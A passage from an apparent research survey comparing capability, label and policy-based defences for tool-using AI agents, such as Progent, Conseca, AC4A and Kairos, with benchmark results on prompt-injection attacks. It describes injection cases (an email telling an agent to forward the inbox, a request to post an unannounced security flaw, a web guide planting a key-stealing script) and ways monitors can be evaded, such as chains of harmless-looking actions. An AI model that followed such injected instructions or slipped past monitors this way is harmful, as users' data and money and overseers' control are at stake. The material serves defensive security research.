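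Writing typed programs can also be hard for a model. On a set of simulated customer-service conversations, TACIT's agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than the same models making ordinary tool calls. LACUNA solved 76.0 percent of such tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 90.0 percent for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par, but a gap of 14 points seems too large for that. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89 percent of the programs written for one group of tasks, so they never ran.

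### Records in a runtime: Agent libOS

In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) considers agents that change after deployment by writing new tools, loading instructions or starting other agents. These changes may expand what an agent can ask for, but must not expand what it is authorised to affect. The runtime records each capability's resource, rights, holder, expiry and remaining uses. It checks this record when an operation accesses the resource, so the same check applies to built-in tools and tools the agent has written.

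Zhang assumes that an attacker may control the model's output and know the name of every tool, file and stored object. These names convey no authority. However, the trusted part is large and includes the runtime, its database, the operating system, the people who give approvals and, within limits, the outside services the agent uses.

An operation can proceed only if the agent has a matching capability, the operation falls within any ceiling set for the task, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and enough of the budget remains. If the agent lacks the capability, the operation cannot proceed even if a person approves it.

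In 33 scripted tasks involving 119 effects, the runtime allowed all the permitted effects and no unauthorised ones. A simple wrapper that passed calls straight to the tools let through 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorised. When Zhang switched off the rule that a child agent's rights must shrink, one unauthorised effect got through. Zhang also ran a real model 12 times on software maintenance, a customer refund, research and data analysis, and every run was safe and successful. Twelve runs are too few to establish a rate, since an agent that failed one time in five would still succeed in all twelve about 7 percent of the time.

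### How the designs compare with Hydra

| Design | What prevents forgery | Delegation | Revocation | Rights amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | only the kernel can write capabilities | the caller can remove rights | designed, but incomplete in 1981 | templates add rights during a call |
| CaMeL | the interpreter assigns the labels | labels stay on values passed between agents | no standing right to withdraw; someone changes the policy function | none, since a label grants no right |
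| AgentCap | signatures, and a check on who presents the token | same action and resource, with no more uses or time | by expiry, by direct revocation, or automatically after repeated refusals | none; the system rejects a wider token |
| TACIT | the compiler forbids ways around the types | a subset for each sub-agent, which the team has not fully tested | a capability ends with the block of code that received it | library code can open wrapped data |
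| Agent libOS | the runtime keeps the records | the same rights or fewer | overrides rights restored from a saved state | none through delegation |

Revocation is easier in these systems than in Hydra, where capabilities could spread to objects throughout the machine. A single runtime can find every copy of a capability, and a token that expires after 30 seconds barely needs revoking. In DelegateGuard, cancelling a task also cancels every right derived from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with five workers that tried to act after their task had ended. DelegateGuard stopped all five, whereas a fixed list of permitted destinations let them proceed.

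Rights amplification has mostly disappeared. In Hydra, it let a print procedure open a bibliography that its caller could not. TACIT comes closest, because an agent can have a contract summarised without being able to read it. In other systems, the tools have the extra power, and may hold passwords and privileges that the agent never receives. In Agent libOS, for example, some tool servers run with the full authority of the host's account. These servers lack the limits set by Hydra's templates, which specified exactly which rights a procedure gained over each object.

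Agent libOS also separates naming a resource from having permission to use it, which Hardy wanted to join. A request names a resource, such as a file path, and the runtime looks for a matching capability. An agent with rights from two sources can therefore use a right from one source for the other's purpose, as the compiler in Hardy's example did, although narrowly limiting each task's rights makes this less likely. Some of Zhang's capabilities forbid actions, and a prohibition overrides a permission. This departs from Cohen and Jefferson's rule for Hydra that an added right must never reduce what its holder can do.

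Once the labels, grants or types are in place, enforcement in all of these designs requires no judgment. DelegateGuard's check tests only set membership, so it takes one or two microseconds, but it does not detect mistakes in the sets themselves. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grants and left the checking code unchanged, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

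### Reading files and sending mail

The main objection to capabilities is that permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find some tax documents and email them to an accountant. The assistant has to search many files and send mail. An injected instruction could make it add a private letter to the email, and the assistant would have valid capabilities for both the letter and the accountant's address. If the attacker controls the accountant's account, the attacker would receive the letter. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox does not help, because it permits both the reading and the sending and does not track the data between them.

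One answer is an AgentCap policy that prevents an agent from holding both kinds of permission in the same session. This stops the leak, but it also stops the assistant from sending the tax documents or sending Alice the electricity receipt. Such rules can also conflict. In a customer-service policy, AgentCap's analysis tool found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold a permission that another rule excluded.

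Tracking the flow of data is more selective. The agent may hold both permissions, and the system refuses only when data from a protected source would reach a forbidden destination. CaMeL's labels list the permitted readers of a value, so a policy could let the accountant receive tax documents and nothing else. Agent libOS compares the sensitivity of the data with what each destination may receive. For some sensitive data, a person can approve a single release of that exact content to a specific destination.

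Labels become less precise once data passes through a model. If a model has read ten files and then writes an email, nobody can tell from the email alone which files influenced it. Agent libOS treats the email as if all ten did. This is safe, but an agent that has read one secret file may be unable to send a harmless greeting, just like the program under Schneider's two-state automaton. TACIT avoids the problem by keeping secrets out of the main model's context, but it needs another model that the user trusts with those secrets.

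Even with accurate labels, a monitor can permit a leak, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as a small theorem. The theorem covers a monitor that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and towards which destination, but ignores the content and the amount of data. If this monitor permits an action that sends harmless data to a place an attacker can read, it must also permit an otherwise identical action that sends a secret, because nothing it considers has changed.

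In one example, an agent that reviews code is allowed to post public comments. After it has read about an unannounced security flaw, an attacker injects an instruction to describe the flaw in a comment. In a test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all nine remaining leaks were comments of this kind.

The theorem assumes fixed labels, so better labels can narrow the gap. In DelegateGuard's adaptive tests, the untrusted worker declared its own labels and could leave one out, which CaMeL's interpreter would not allow. A designer could also give the unannounced flaw a separate label and forbid that label in public comments. But any two pieces of text with the same label remain interchangeable, and someone has to decide what each label covers.

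Inspecting the content closes the gap but can block most legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared five kinds of control in 450 scripted runs. A monitor that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks, but it completed only 20 percent of the tasks when no attack was present. Four of the five workflows were meant to deliver protected information to the user or to an internal record, and the monitor could not distinguish these deliveries from leaks. DelegateGuard completed every task but leaked in 20 percent of the attacked runs.

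Flow tracking does not always reduce task completion this much. AgentCap's checks together lowered the completion rate by 3 to 12 points, and TACIT's wrapper did not lower it at all in its own experiment. That experiment was a favourable case because the agents could finish tasks such as summarising an incident report without sending a secret to anyone except the user. The accountant's email is a harder case because the task requires private documents to leave the machine.

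## What an agent's policy must say, and who writes it

How well capabilities and labels protect a system depends on the policy they enforce. In the tests of DelegateGuard, one unnecessary destination in the initial grants let two thirds of the attacks succeed, even though the checking code worked correctly. Somebody has to write grants that fit the task, and doing this for an agent is harder than setting the permissions on a file.

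### Why a task is harder to describe than a file

A file permission connects a user, an operation and a file, all of which exist before anyone asks for access. An agent's policy has to cover more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places where a designer must set least privilege: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the arguments may contain, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Setting all of these by hand would take longer than doing a small task such as paying this month's electricity bill.

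Even a very detailed policy can grant an agent too much access, because the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to write a report from some approved records. It could process the records on the user's machine, or retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce a good report, someone who sees only the second may confirm that it needs every permission it requests, grant them all, and still give the agent far more access than the report required.

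Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, let A(π) be the permissions that plan π needs, and let G be the permissions currently granted. The agent looks for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that

A(π) ⊆ G,

which means that every permission the plan needs is already in the grant. If no plan qualifies, the agent can request a specific extra permission, offer a more modest result or ask the user what they meant.

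Models do not reliably choose the less privileged plan on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

It is also not always clear which plan requires less permission. One plan may read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and neither set of permissions contains the other. MiniScope is a system that selects permissions for a proposed plan. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it orders permissions by which ones contain others. For example, permission to manage a calendar contains permission to read it. Where this ordering leaves a choice, an optimizer picks the lowest-cost set under a cost model, and MiniScope's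 designers do not discuss whether there is only one such set. Whoever sets those costs is making policy, even though the result looks like a calculation.

A policy must also specify which documents may influence which decisions. Suppose the user allows the agent to send the finished report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a retrieved document includes a request to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, and both might have been written in good faith. The agent can use the directory to identify the contact because the user left that detail open, but copying Bob would add a new recipient, which only someone with authority over the grant can do.

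Restricting what a source can write does not solve this. Zhou and Zhang imagine a source that can only answer "yes" or "no" when the agent asks whether someone has approved a draft for release. A one-word answer cannot contain an injected instruction, but if the wrong source answered "yes", the agent would send confidential material out of the company. Users can also delegate authority on purpose. A user who asks an agent to do the tasks on a manager's list gives that list authority it would not otherwise have, and a careful policy would limit that authority to certain kinds of action.

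Other limits apply to a whole task rather than a single call. Suppose a user allows one purchase, and the agent hands the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one item. Both can stay within their limits and the user will still receive two items. Retries can cause the same problem. If a shop does not respond, the order may already have gone through, and repeating it may buy a second item.

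Zhou and Zhang propose a record that all the agents share. Before buying, an agent must reserve the one permitted purchase in a single indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both reserve it. Each purchase also has an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the shop can recognize a repeat. Both techniques are standard in distributed systems, where a program normally retries the same request. But an agent that gets no reply may make a new plan, perhaps splitting the order or switching to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match. Withdrawing the permission at that point blocks a retry but doesn't reveal whether the first order succeeded. The record has to keep the reservation until somebody finds out, which may delay legitimate work.

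### Rules written by people

The most direct approach is for people to write the rules in a small formal language. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule triggered before any bank transfer might check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan. When people write the rules, no part of the policy is learned, and all of it is in place before the agent reads anything.

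Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79 percent of those that risked breaking something. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged most of the risky programs, and a person made the final decision. In one category, the people who inspected the 24 flagged programs judged all of them harmless.

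The team wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that anyone would have thought of them in advance.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a similar approach there in *Agent Safety is a Box*. The agent runs in an environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, and the gateway checks each tool call against rules written in a language called Cedar. His sample rule permits a refund if the caller is the account "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. Customers who do not want to learn Cedar can write a policy in ordinary language, and the product converts it to Cedar.

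Brooker reports no measurements. He argues that a company whose gateway enforces a limit on refunds can work out how much it could lose without knowing about the latest injection attack. This is right if the rule expresses the limit the company intended. The policy he describes in words allows only one refund per order, for no more than the original price. His sample rule, presumably chosen to show the syntax, enforces neither limit. It would permit a refund of 499 on an item that cost 20, and permit it again a minute later. To enforce both limits, the gateway would have to look up the order and keep a record of earlier refunds.

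### Rules written by a model

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a general assistant might receive. Several designs have a model generate the rules instead, and these designs differ mainly in what input the model gets.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they showed o1 a tenth of the benchmark cases and tested its rules on the rest. The coding rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs. The robot rules had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, which would mean that nearly everything they stopped was hazardous but that they missed more than a quarter of the hazards. The paper also gives 96 percent as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which does not fit a recall of 71 percent. For driving, o1 wrote rules without any example cases, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

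These rules were general, and people could inspect them before using them. Conseca, introduced in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), writes a new policy for each request. A prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes the policy, so Conseca gives that model only the user's request, the tool descriptions, and context the developer has marked as trusted. For each operation, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, writes a pattern that the arguments must match, and gives a reason in plain language. Ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes. The model writes the entire policy, but it finishes before the agent opens any email.

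In one example, Alice asks for replies to her urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail from her account if the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. The stated reason for the sending rule limits recipients to people on her list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. Conseca relies on experts to notice when a rule doesn't match its stated reason.

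Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. They also planted an email asking that all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities be forwarded to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what the urgent emails requested. This test illustrates how the design works, but it used only one planted message and so cannot establish an attack success rate.

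The design has two limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. The model may misjudge what the user wants or what is socially appropriate. It also cannot write rules for details it is not allowed to read, so it has to guess which rules to write when a user asks it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Trusting more context would help it guess, but would also give attackers more places to hide instructions. For instance, the prototype trusts file names, and the name of a downloaded file may come from whoever sent it.

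Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the model revise its policy as the agent learns more. To keep an attacker from exploiting this, they use an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. If *P* is the current policy and *P′* the proposed one, the solver checks whether

allowed(*P′*) ⊆ allowed(*P*),

where allowed(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* permits. If this holds, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever is in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week".

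1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that permits one search, for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The solver detects an expansion, and someone has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name, which is a narrowing, so the restriction applies immediately.
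4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The solver checks a logical condition, so persuasive wording in injected text has no effect on it. It guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval, but the approved set may already be too large. Between the second and third steps, the policy allowed Slack messages to anyone, so an injection arriving then could have made the agent message anyone without expanding the policy.

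Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee had no effect on the results. The protection came from how narrowly the model wrote the rules. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent.

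When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, largely because the reviewer in the experiment would always refuse a malicious address. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, which is a more useful finding because it means a real user would have relatively few requests to consider.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which also has a model predict what a coding task will need. The runtime turns the prediction into a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any text from the project or the tools is available. Sub-agents can receive only authority within that ceiling.

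### Rules an agent writes for itself

In ActPlane, the working agent can write rules too. Zheng and colleagues chose this because the agent has read the project and can fill in details missing from the written instructions. For example, once it has found the command that runs the tests, it can write a rule that kills any attempt to commit unless the tests have passed since the code last changed.

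An agent that could write any rule could also write itself permissions. ActPlane prevents this by giving each group of processes, called a domain, the policy

policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*).

Domain *D* inherits every rule of the domain above it, and its local rules can only add restrictions. Code in the kernel checks each new rule and rejects any that would weaken an inherited one, including any that would trigger an exception to it. For example, if an inherited rule forbids something "unless" a certain label is present, the agent cannot create that label.

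A rule counts as higher authority based only on when it arrived. Everything loaded before the agent starts binds the agent, whether a person or a model wrote it. An attacker who takes over the agent can do no worse to the policy than drop the rules the agent added, and the earlier ones stay in force. Zheng and colleagues promise security only for these earlier rules and describe the agent's own additions as "compliance assistance".

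The test of the earlier layer used 361 workplace tasks whose instructions led to something harmful, such as leaking passwords. A model wrote rules from each task description before the agent began. The agent did harm in 106 tasks without the rules, and the rules stopped it in 78 of these. They also interfered in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. These conditions favor a model that reads only the request, because the danger was in the request and not in, for example, an instruction hidden in a web page.

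Zheng and colleagues used 21 coding tasks to test rules written during the work. One agent wrote the first rules from the task description, then submitted 110 changes to refine them for the sub-agent that carried out the tasks. With ActPlane, scores for doing what the user had specifically asked rose by 9.9 points compared with no enforcement, but scores for complying with rules rose by only 2.8 points.

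### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

A correct policy can still fail before it reaches the component that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary, *S*, to Alice. The written policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential for the mail service that contains only a general right to send mail. The service confirms that the credential is genuine and will deliver anything to anyone, even though every component has followed its own rules.

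Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system violates:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

- *P* is the policy that the user approved.
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is every effect that those controls would allow, whether or not the agent ever causes it.
- α translates concrete effects, such as a request to a mail server, into the terms of the policy, such as content and recipient.
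- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows, in the same terms.

In the mail example, ⟦*P*⟧ has one member, the pair (*S*, Alice). The credential would also let the agent send *S* to Bob, or a private letter to Alice. α translates these actions into the policy's terms as (*S*, Bob) and (letter, Alice). Neither belongs to ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails even if the agent never sends them. To fix this, either the mail service or a gateway in front of it can check the content and the recipient. Then only (*S*, Alice) is possible, and the condition holds.

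Controls that blocked all mail would also satisfy the condition, since it rules out excess authority but does not require the system to be useful. For a limit such as one purchase, ⟦*P*⟧ has to contain whole sequences of actions, because whether a purchase is allowed depends on the actions before it.

A computer can check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the tool descriptions must be written in a logical language simple enough that a computer can always decide whether the condition holds. The controls must cover every route to an effect, which is complete mediation. Finally, α must never understate what a call does. This may be the hardest requirement to ensure, because it depends on what other people's software does behind its interface.

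*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) relies on this kind of translation for every call. Each application describes its data as a tree; a calendar, for example, might be divided into years, months and days. A permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and permission for a month covers all its days. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application's developer determines which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call if none are left. For agents that use a web browser, it applies the same permissions by hiding parts of the page.

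The subtraction is a mechanism in Hydra's sense. AC4A does not interpret the names of months and would accept an invented one as readily as March. For the same reason, it cannot detect errors in the developer's function. Suppose the user has granted access to January, and a call reads appointments from January to the middle of February. If the function reports only January, AC4A will allow the call, and the agent will read two weeks of appointments that the user never agreed to share.

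Such mistakes are easy to make. The paper's sample calendar function chooses the action from words in the operation's name. Names containing "create" or "add" count as creating, names containing "update" or "edit" count as writing, and any other name counts as reading. An operation called "delete_event" would therefore need only permission to read.

Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a simple game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. It blocked the agent from reading data for July when the user had granted access only to June, and from booking a flight until the user permitted that specific flight. They report no success rates, and they consider writing and maintaining correct mappings the biggest practical limitation. The permission language also has no simple way to allow only checkouts below 200 dollars, which a Cedar rule can do with one comparison.

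Zhou and Zhang propose that every tool come with an *effect contract* describing the data the tool may read or send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. An enforcement program could compare a call's possible effects with the policy before allowing it. The contracts would need constant maintenance, since a tool may start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments.

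### A model as the author of policy

Hydra's distinction between mechanism and policy seems to remain intact if a model only writes rules and a separate program enforces them. If the model makes an error, the program enforces the wrong policy exactly as written, just as it would enforce a mistyped clearance. The table shows how much of the policy is learned in each design.

| Design | What is learned | What is settled before the agent reads untrusted text |
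|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, hand-written rules | nothing | all the rules |
| AgentSpec with o1 | the rules and the code that tests their conditions | all the rules |
| Cedar at a gateway | nothing, if people write the rules | all the rules |
| Conseca | the whole policy, for each request | the whole policy |
| Progent | the first policy and its updates | the first policy and any standing rules |
| ActPlane | the concrete rules, when a model writes them | every rule loaded before the start |
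| AC4A | nothing, unless a model drafts the permissions | the mapping from calls to permissions |

Shi and colleagues tried several models as policy writers without changing Progent's checker, and attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 5 percent of the time with each model. The policy is therefore replaceable in the way Hydra's designers wanted. The checker also requires no interpretation, since its solver compares sets of calls without evaluating whether a recipient is sensible.

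The errors in o1's rules were also of the predicted kind. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Its rule for protecting critical configuration files covered the files named in its examples but missed similar ones. In each case the program enforced the rule exactly as written. A person can also find such a mistake by reading the rule and correct it in a line or two, which is impossible when a model follows an injected instruction.

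But a policy that people can inspect helps only if someone inspects it. The researcher in Hydra's bibliography example decided once who could read his annotations, and had time to think about it. Conseca writes a policy for every request within seconds, and users don't have to review it. AC4A has an extreme setting, which its designers call "YOLO", in which a model grants whatever permission the agent was just missing and the agent tries again. The enforcement code still works and the log is complete, but the separate enforcer no longer limits what the agent can do, because the policy changes to fit each request. Sharma and Grossman say this mode is not secure.

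An attacker can also exploit a policy without influencing its author. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's control could predict the rules Conseca would write and choose a series of actions that each look harmless. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it would allow them all. The paper also objects that the design assumes the model writing the policy is safe. This objection seems to me to weaken the guarantee more than the enforcement, because the guarantee can be no better than the policy.

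The boundary between the two parts is less clear with o1's AgentSpec rules, because the model wrote the Python functions that check whether a condition holds, and the monitor runs them. The monitor as a whole therefore contains code that nobody has verified and no longer meets Anderson's third criterion.

These systems therefore still separate mechanism from policy, but how much protection the separation gives depends on what limits the policy's author. Hydra's kernel protected other users from a faulty policy module, and ActPlane's inherited rules have a similar role for agents. In Progent, an organization can write standing rules by hand that override the model's proposals. Such limits restrict the damage a bad policy can do, whereas without them the system guarantees only that it will enforce the policy correctly.

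Standing limits cannot cover every case. For the electricity bill, a person could cap payments at 150 euros and restrict them to saved payees, and a model could narrow this to a single payment this month. If the company really has changed banks, the policy should also allow the new account, but the only evidence for the change is a message in the mailbox. Progent's solver can show that adding the account would expand the policy, but it cannot determine whether the message is true.

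## A language model that decides what the rules leave open

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can hold a doubtful action while the agent carries on working, and have a second language model decide later whether to let the action through. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions has to risk a mistake in doubtful cases. For example, when a message says that the electricity company has changed banks, allowing the payment could send money to a thief, and refusing it could block a legitimate bill.

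Hempel and colleagues cite the 1975 Hydra paper on separating policy from mechanism and apply its terms to their design. The mechanism is *confinement*, which ensures that the agent can affect the outside world only through the monitor. The policy is *authorization*, the choice of which effects to let through. An effect is anything that becomes visible outside, such as a changed file or a request to a website. Written rules cover most authorization decisions, and the second model makes the rest.

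### The monitor at the edge of the virtual machine

The agent, its tools and every program it starts run inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Three channels connect it to the user's working directory, the network and the user's terminal. The monitor runs on the host computer, beyond the agent's reach, and handles everything that crosses these channels. Whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it wrote, the monitor receives file operations or network requests, so the agent cannot avoid the check by writing a script.

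Confinement provides three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees hold even if the agent is completely hostile, as long as there are no other channels and the host and the monitor work correctly. The agent also has to reach the company that runs its model, so the monitor logs that traffic and lets it pass, on the assumption that the company is not helping the attacker. The guarantees do not cover escapes from the virtual machine.

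Hempel and colleagues assume that their trusted computing base is small enough to verify, as Anderson required. It includes the host, the virtual machine software, a layered file system and a proxy that decrypts web traffic, which is far more code than the few thousand instructions Anderson had in mind.

### Release, refuse or defer

The operator, the person who deploys the monitor, writes a short file that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor then answers three questions about each effect.

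1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

The monitor releases the effect if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, and defers it otherwise. Only the steering values have to be trusted, because a summary of an email, for example, has to contain text from the email.

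The monitor cannot follow a value through the agent's model, so it compares what goes in with what comes out. It keeps a set *T* of the values that the agent has received from trusted sources, including the user's request if the operator trusts it. A value *x* counts as trusted if

norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*,

where norm puts a value into lower case and removes its spaces. Nothing the agent sends out can add to *T*.

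For sensitive data, the monitor searches the whole of an outgoing effect for any fragment of that data, such as a secret key embedded in a web address. This search is deliberately broader than the one for trusted values, because failing to recognise a secret may leak it, while failing to recognise a trusted value only defers an effect unnecessarily.

Suppose the operator has declared the user's list of saved payees trusted, and the assistant has read it. A payment to the electricity company's old account passes the second question because the account number is on the list. The new account number appears only in an email, so the monitor defers a payment to that account.

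### Holding an effect while the agent continues

To illustrate the benefit of waiting, Hempel and colleagues describe an agent setting up a software project. In a guide on the web, the agent reads an instruction to install a script that will run whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them would break ordinary work, but this one may be malicious. The monitor holds the installation and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. A rule blocks that request, and the deciding model discards the script based on this evidence.

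Like an edit automaton, the monitor suppresses an action and may insert it later. How it does so depends on the effect:

- It applies changes to files to a copy that only the agent can use. The real directory stays as it was until the monitor releases the changes.
- It stops a request that changes something elsewhere, such as a payment, at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It cannot postpone a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the contents. The model has to decide before the request goes out, without any later evidence.

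The agent's next actions may depend on the held effect, so the monitor also holds the effects that follow and treats them all as one group. If the model refuses the group, the monitor discards it, and no one outside sees any trace of those actions. The agent's context still contains the stand-in reply, so the monitor sends the agent a notice listing the effects that did not happen and instructing it to continue with the rest of the task.

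The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. The model must decide on that group when a second effect needs holding or when a request would change something outside, so it may have to decide before it has much evidence.

### The limits on the deciding model

The deciding model is separate from the agent and has no tools. It receives the user's request, the operator's rules, the held effects, a record of the agent's actions and the untrusted text behind them. The monitor describes where each value came from, for instance that it came from a certain file and not from the user's message. It doesn't label the value "untrusted" because a language model tends to read that word as a verdict. The model answers "release" or "refuse" for each effect, and the monitor treats a failed call or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

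The model decides only the effects that the rules defer. It cannot block an effect the rules have released or override their refusal. If the model refused all deferred effects, Kairos would become a strict monitor that releases only what the rules approve. Any other set of decisions can only add to those releases.

OpenAI's commercial coding agent, Codex, uses a model in a similarly limited role. Its documentation page *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that decides only requests to leave the sandbox and calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer decides before an action runs, so it cannot take the consequences into account, whereas the model in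 Kairos sometimes can.

These limits restrict the model only as far as the operator's rules do. If the operator forbids deleting a project's history, the model cannot release such a deletion, whatever argument it is given. If no rule forbids anything, the model can release every effect that the other rules did not approve.

### Results on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues ran Kairos and several other defences on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the deciding model. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

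To compare defences that differ in both safety and usefulness, they used a score from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024):

score = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate).

For Kairos, this is 85.1 × (1 − 0.027) = 82.8.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Benign utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 59.8% | 82.7% | 43.8 |
| Progent | 11.5% | 57.6% | 78.2% | 69.2 |
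| CaMeL | 0.2% | 40.7% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
| Kairos, strict | about the same as Kairos | 34.7% | 42.7% | about 41.5 |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 69.5% | 85.1% | 82.8 |

The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 2.4 points higher with Kairos than without it. This difference is probably chance, since a monitor that only holds or blocks actions has no obvious way to help with those tasks, and it suggests how much such figures can vary between runs. The improvement under attack has a plausible cause, because an agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, and the monitor's notice prompts it to resume.

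Progent did worse here than in its developers' own test, where 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o as the agent. The two teams used different models and setups. Progent's worse result here does not affect the ranking, because even if no attack had succeeded, its score would have been 78.2, its benign utility. CaMeL's low completion rate is partly due to the model, since CaMeL completed most tasks with o4-mini-high in the results that Odersky and colleagues reproduce.

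Kairos also scored highest with two other agent models, but its lead over Progent shrank from 13.6 points with GPT-4.1 to 5.8 with Qwen3.6-35B and 2.2 with Llama-3.3-70B.

The score is open to question. It ranks CaMeL below an agent with no defence, although attacks succeeded against that agent in nearly half of the cases and against CaMeL in one of 500. Few banks would agree with that ranking. Reducing Kairos's attack success from 2.7 to 0.2 percent would prevent more than nine in ten of the attacks that still succeed, but would raise its score by only 2.1 points.

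*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) uses the same formula but replaces benign utility with the tasks completed under attack. With this formula, Kairos scores 67.6, Progent 51.0, CaMeL 40.6 and the undefended agent 31.7. Kairos still comes first, but CaMeL moves above the undefended agent.

### What the rules and the model each contributed

The rules alone released 83 percent of the effects in ordinary runs and 72 percent in runs with an attack. The model released all but one of the effects the rules left to it in ordinary runs, and refused more than half of them under attack. Consulting the model increased token use by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack, whereas CaMeL reportedly uses nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

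The strict version refused everything the rules did not approve. It completed half as many ordinary tasks and stopped about the same share of attacks. Hempel and colleagues conclude that the rules provide security, and that deferral and the model restore usefulness.

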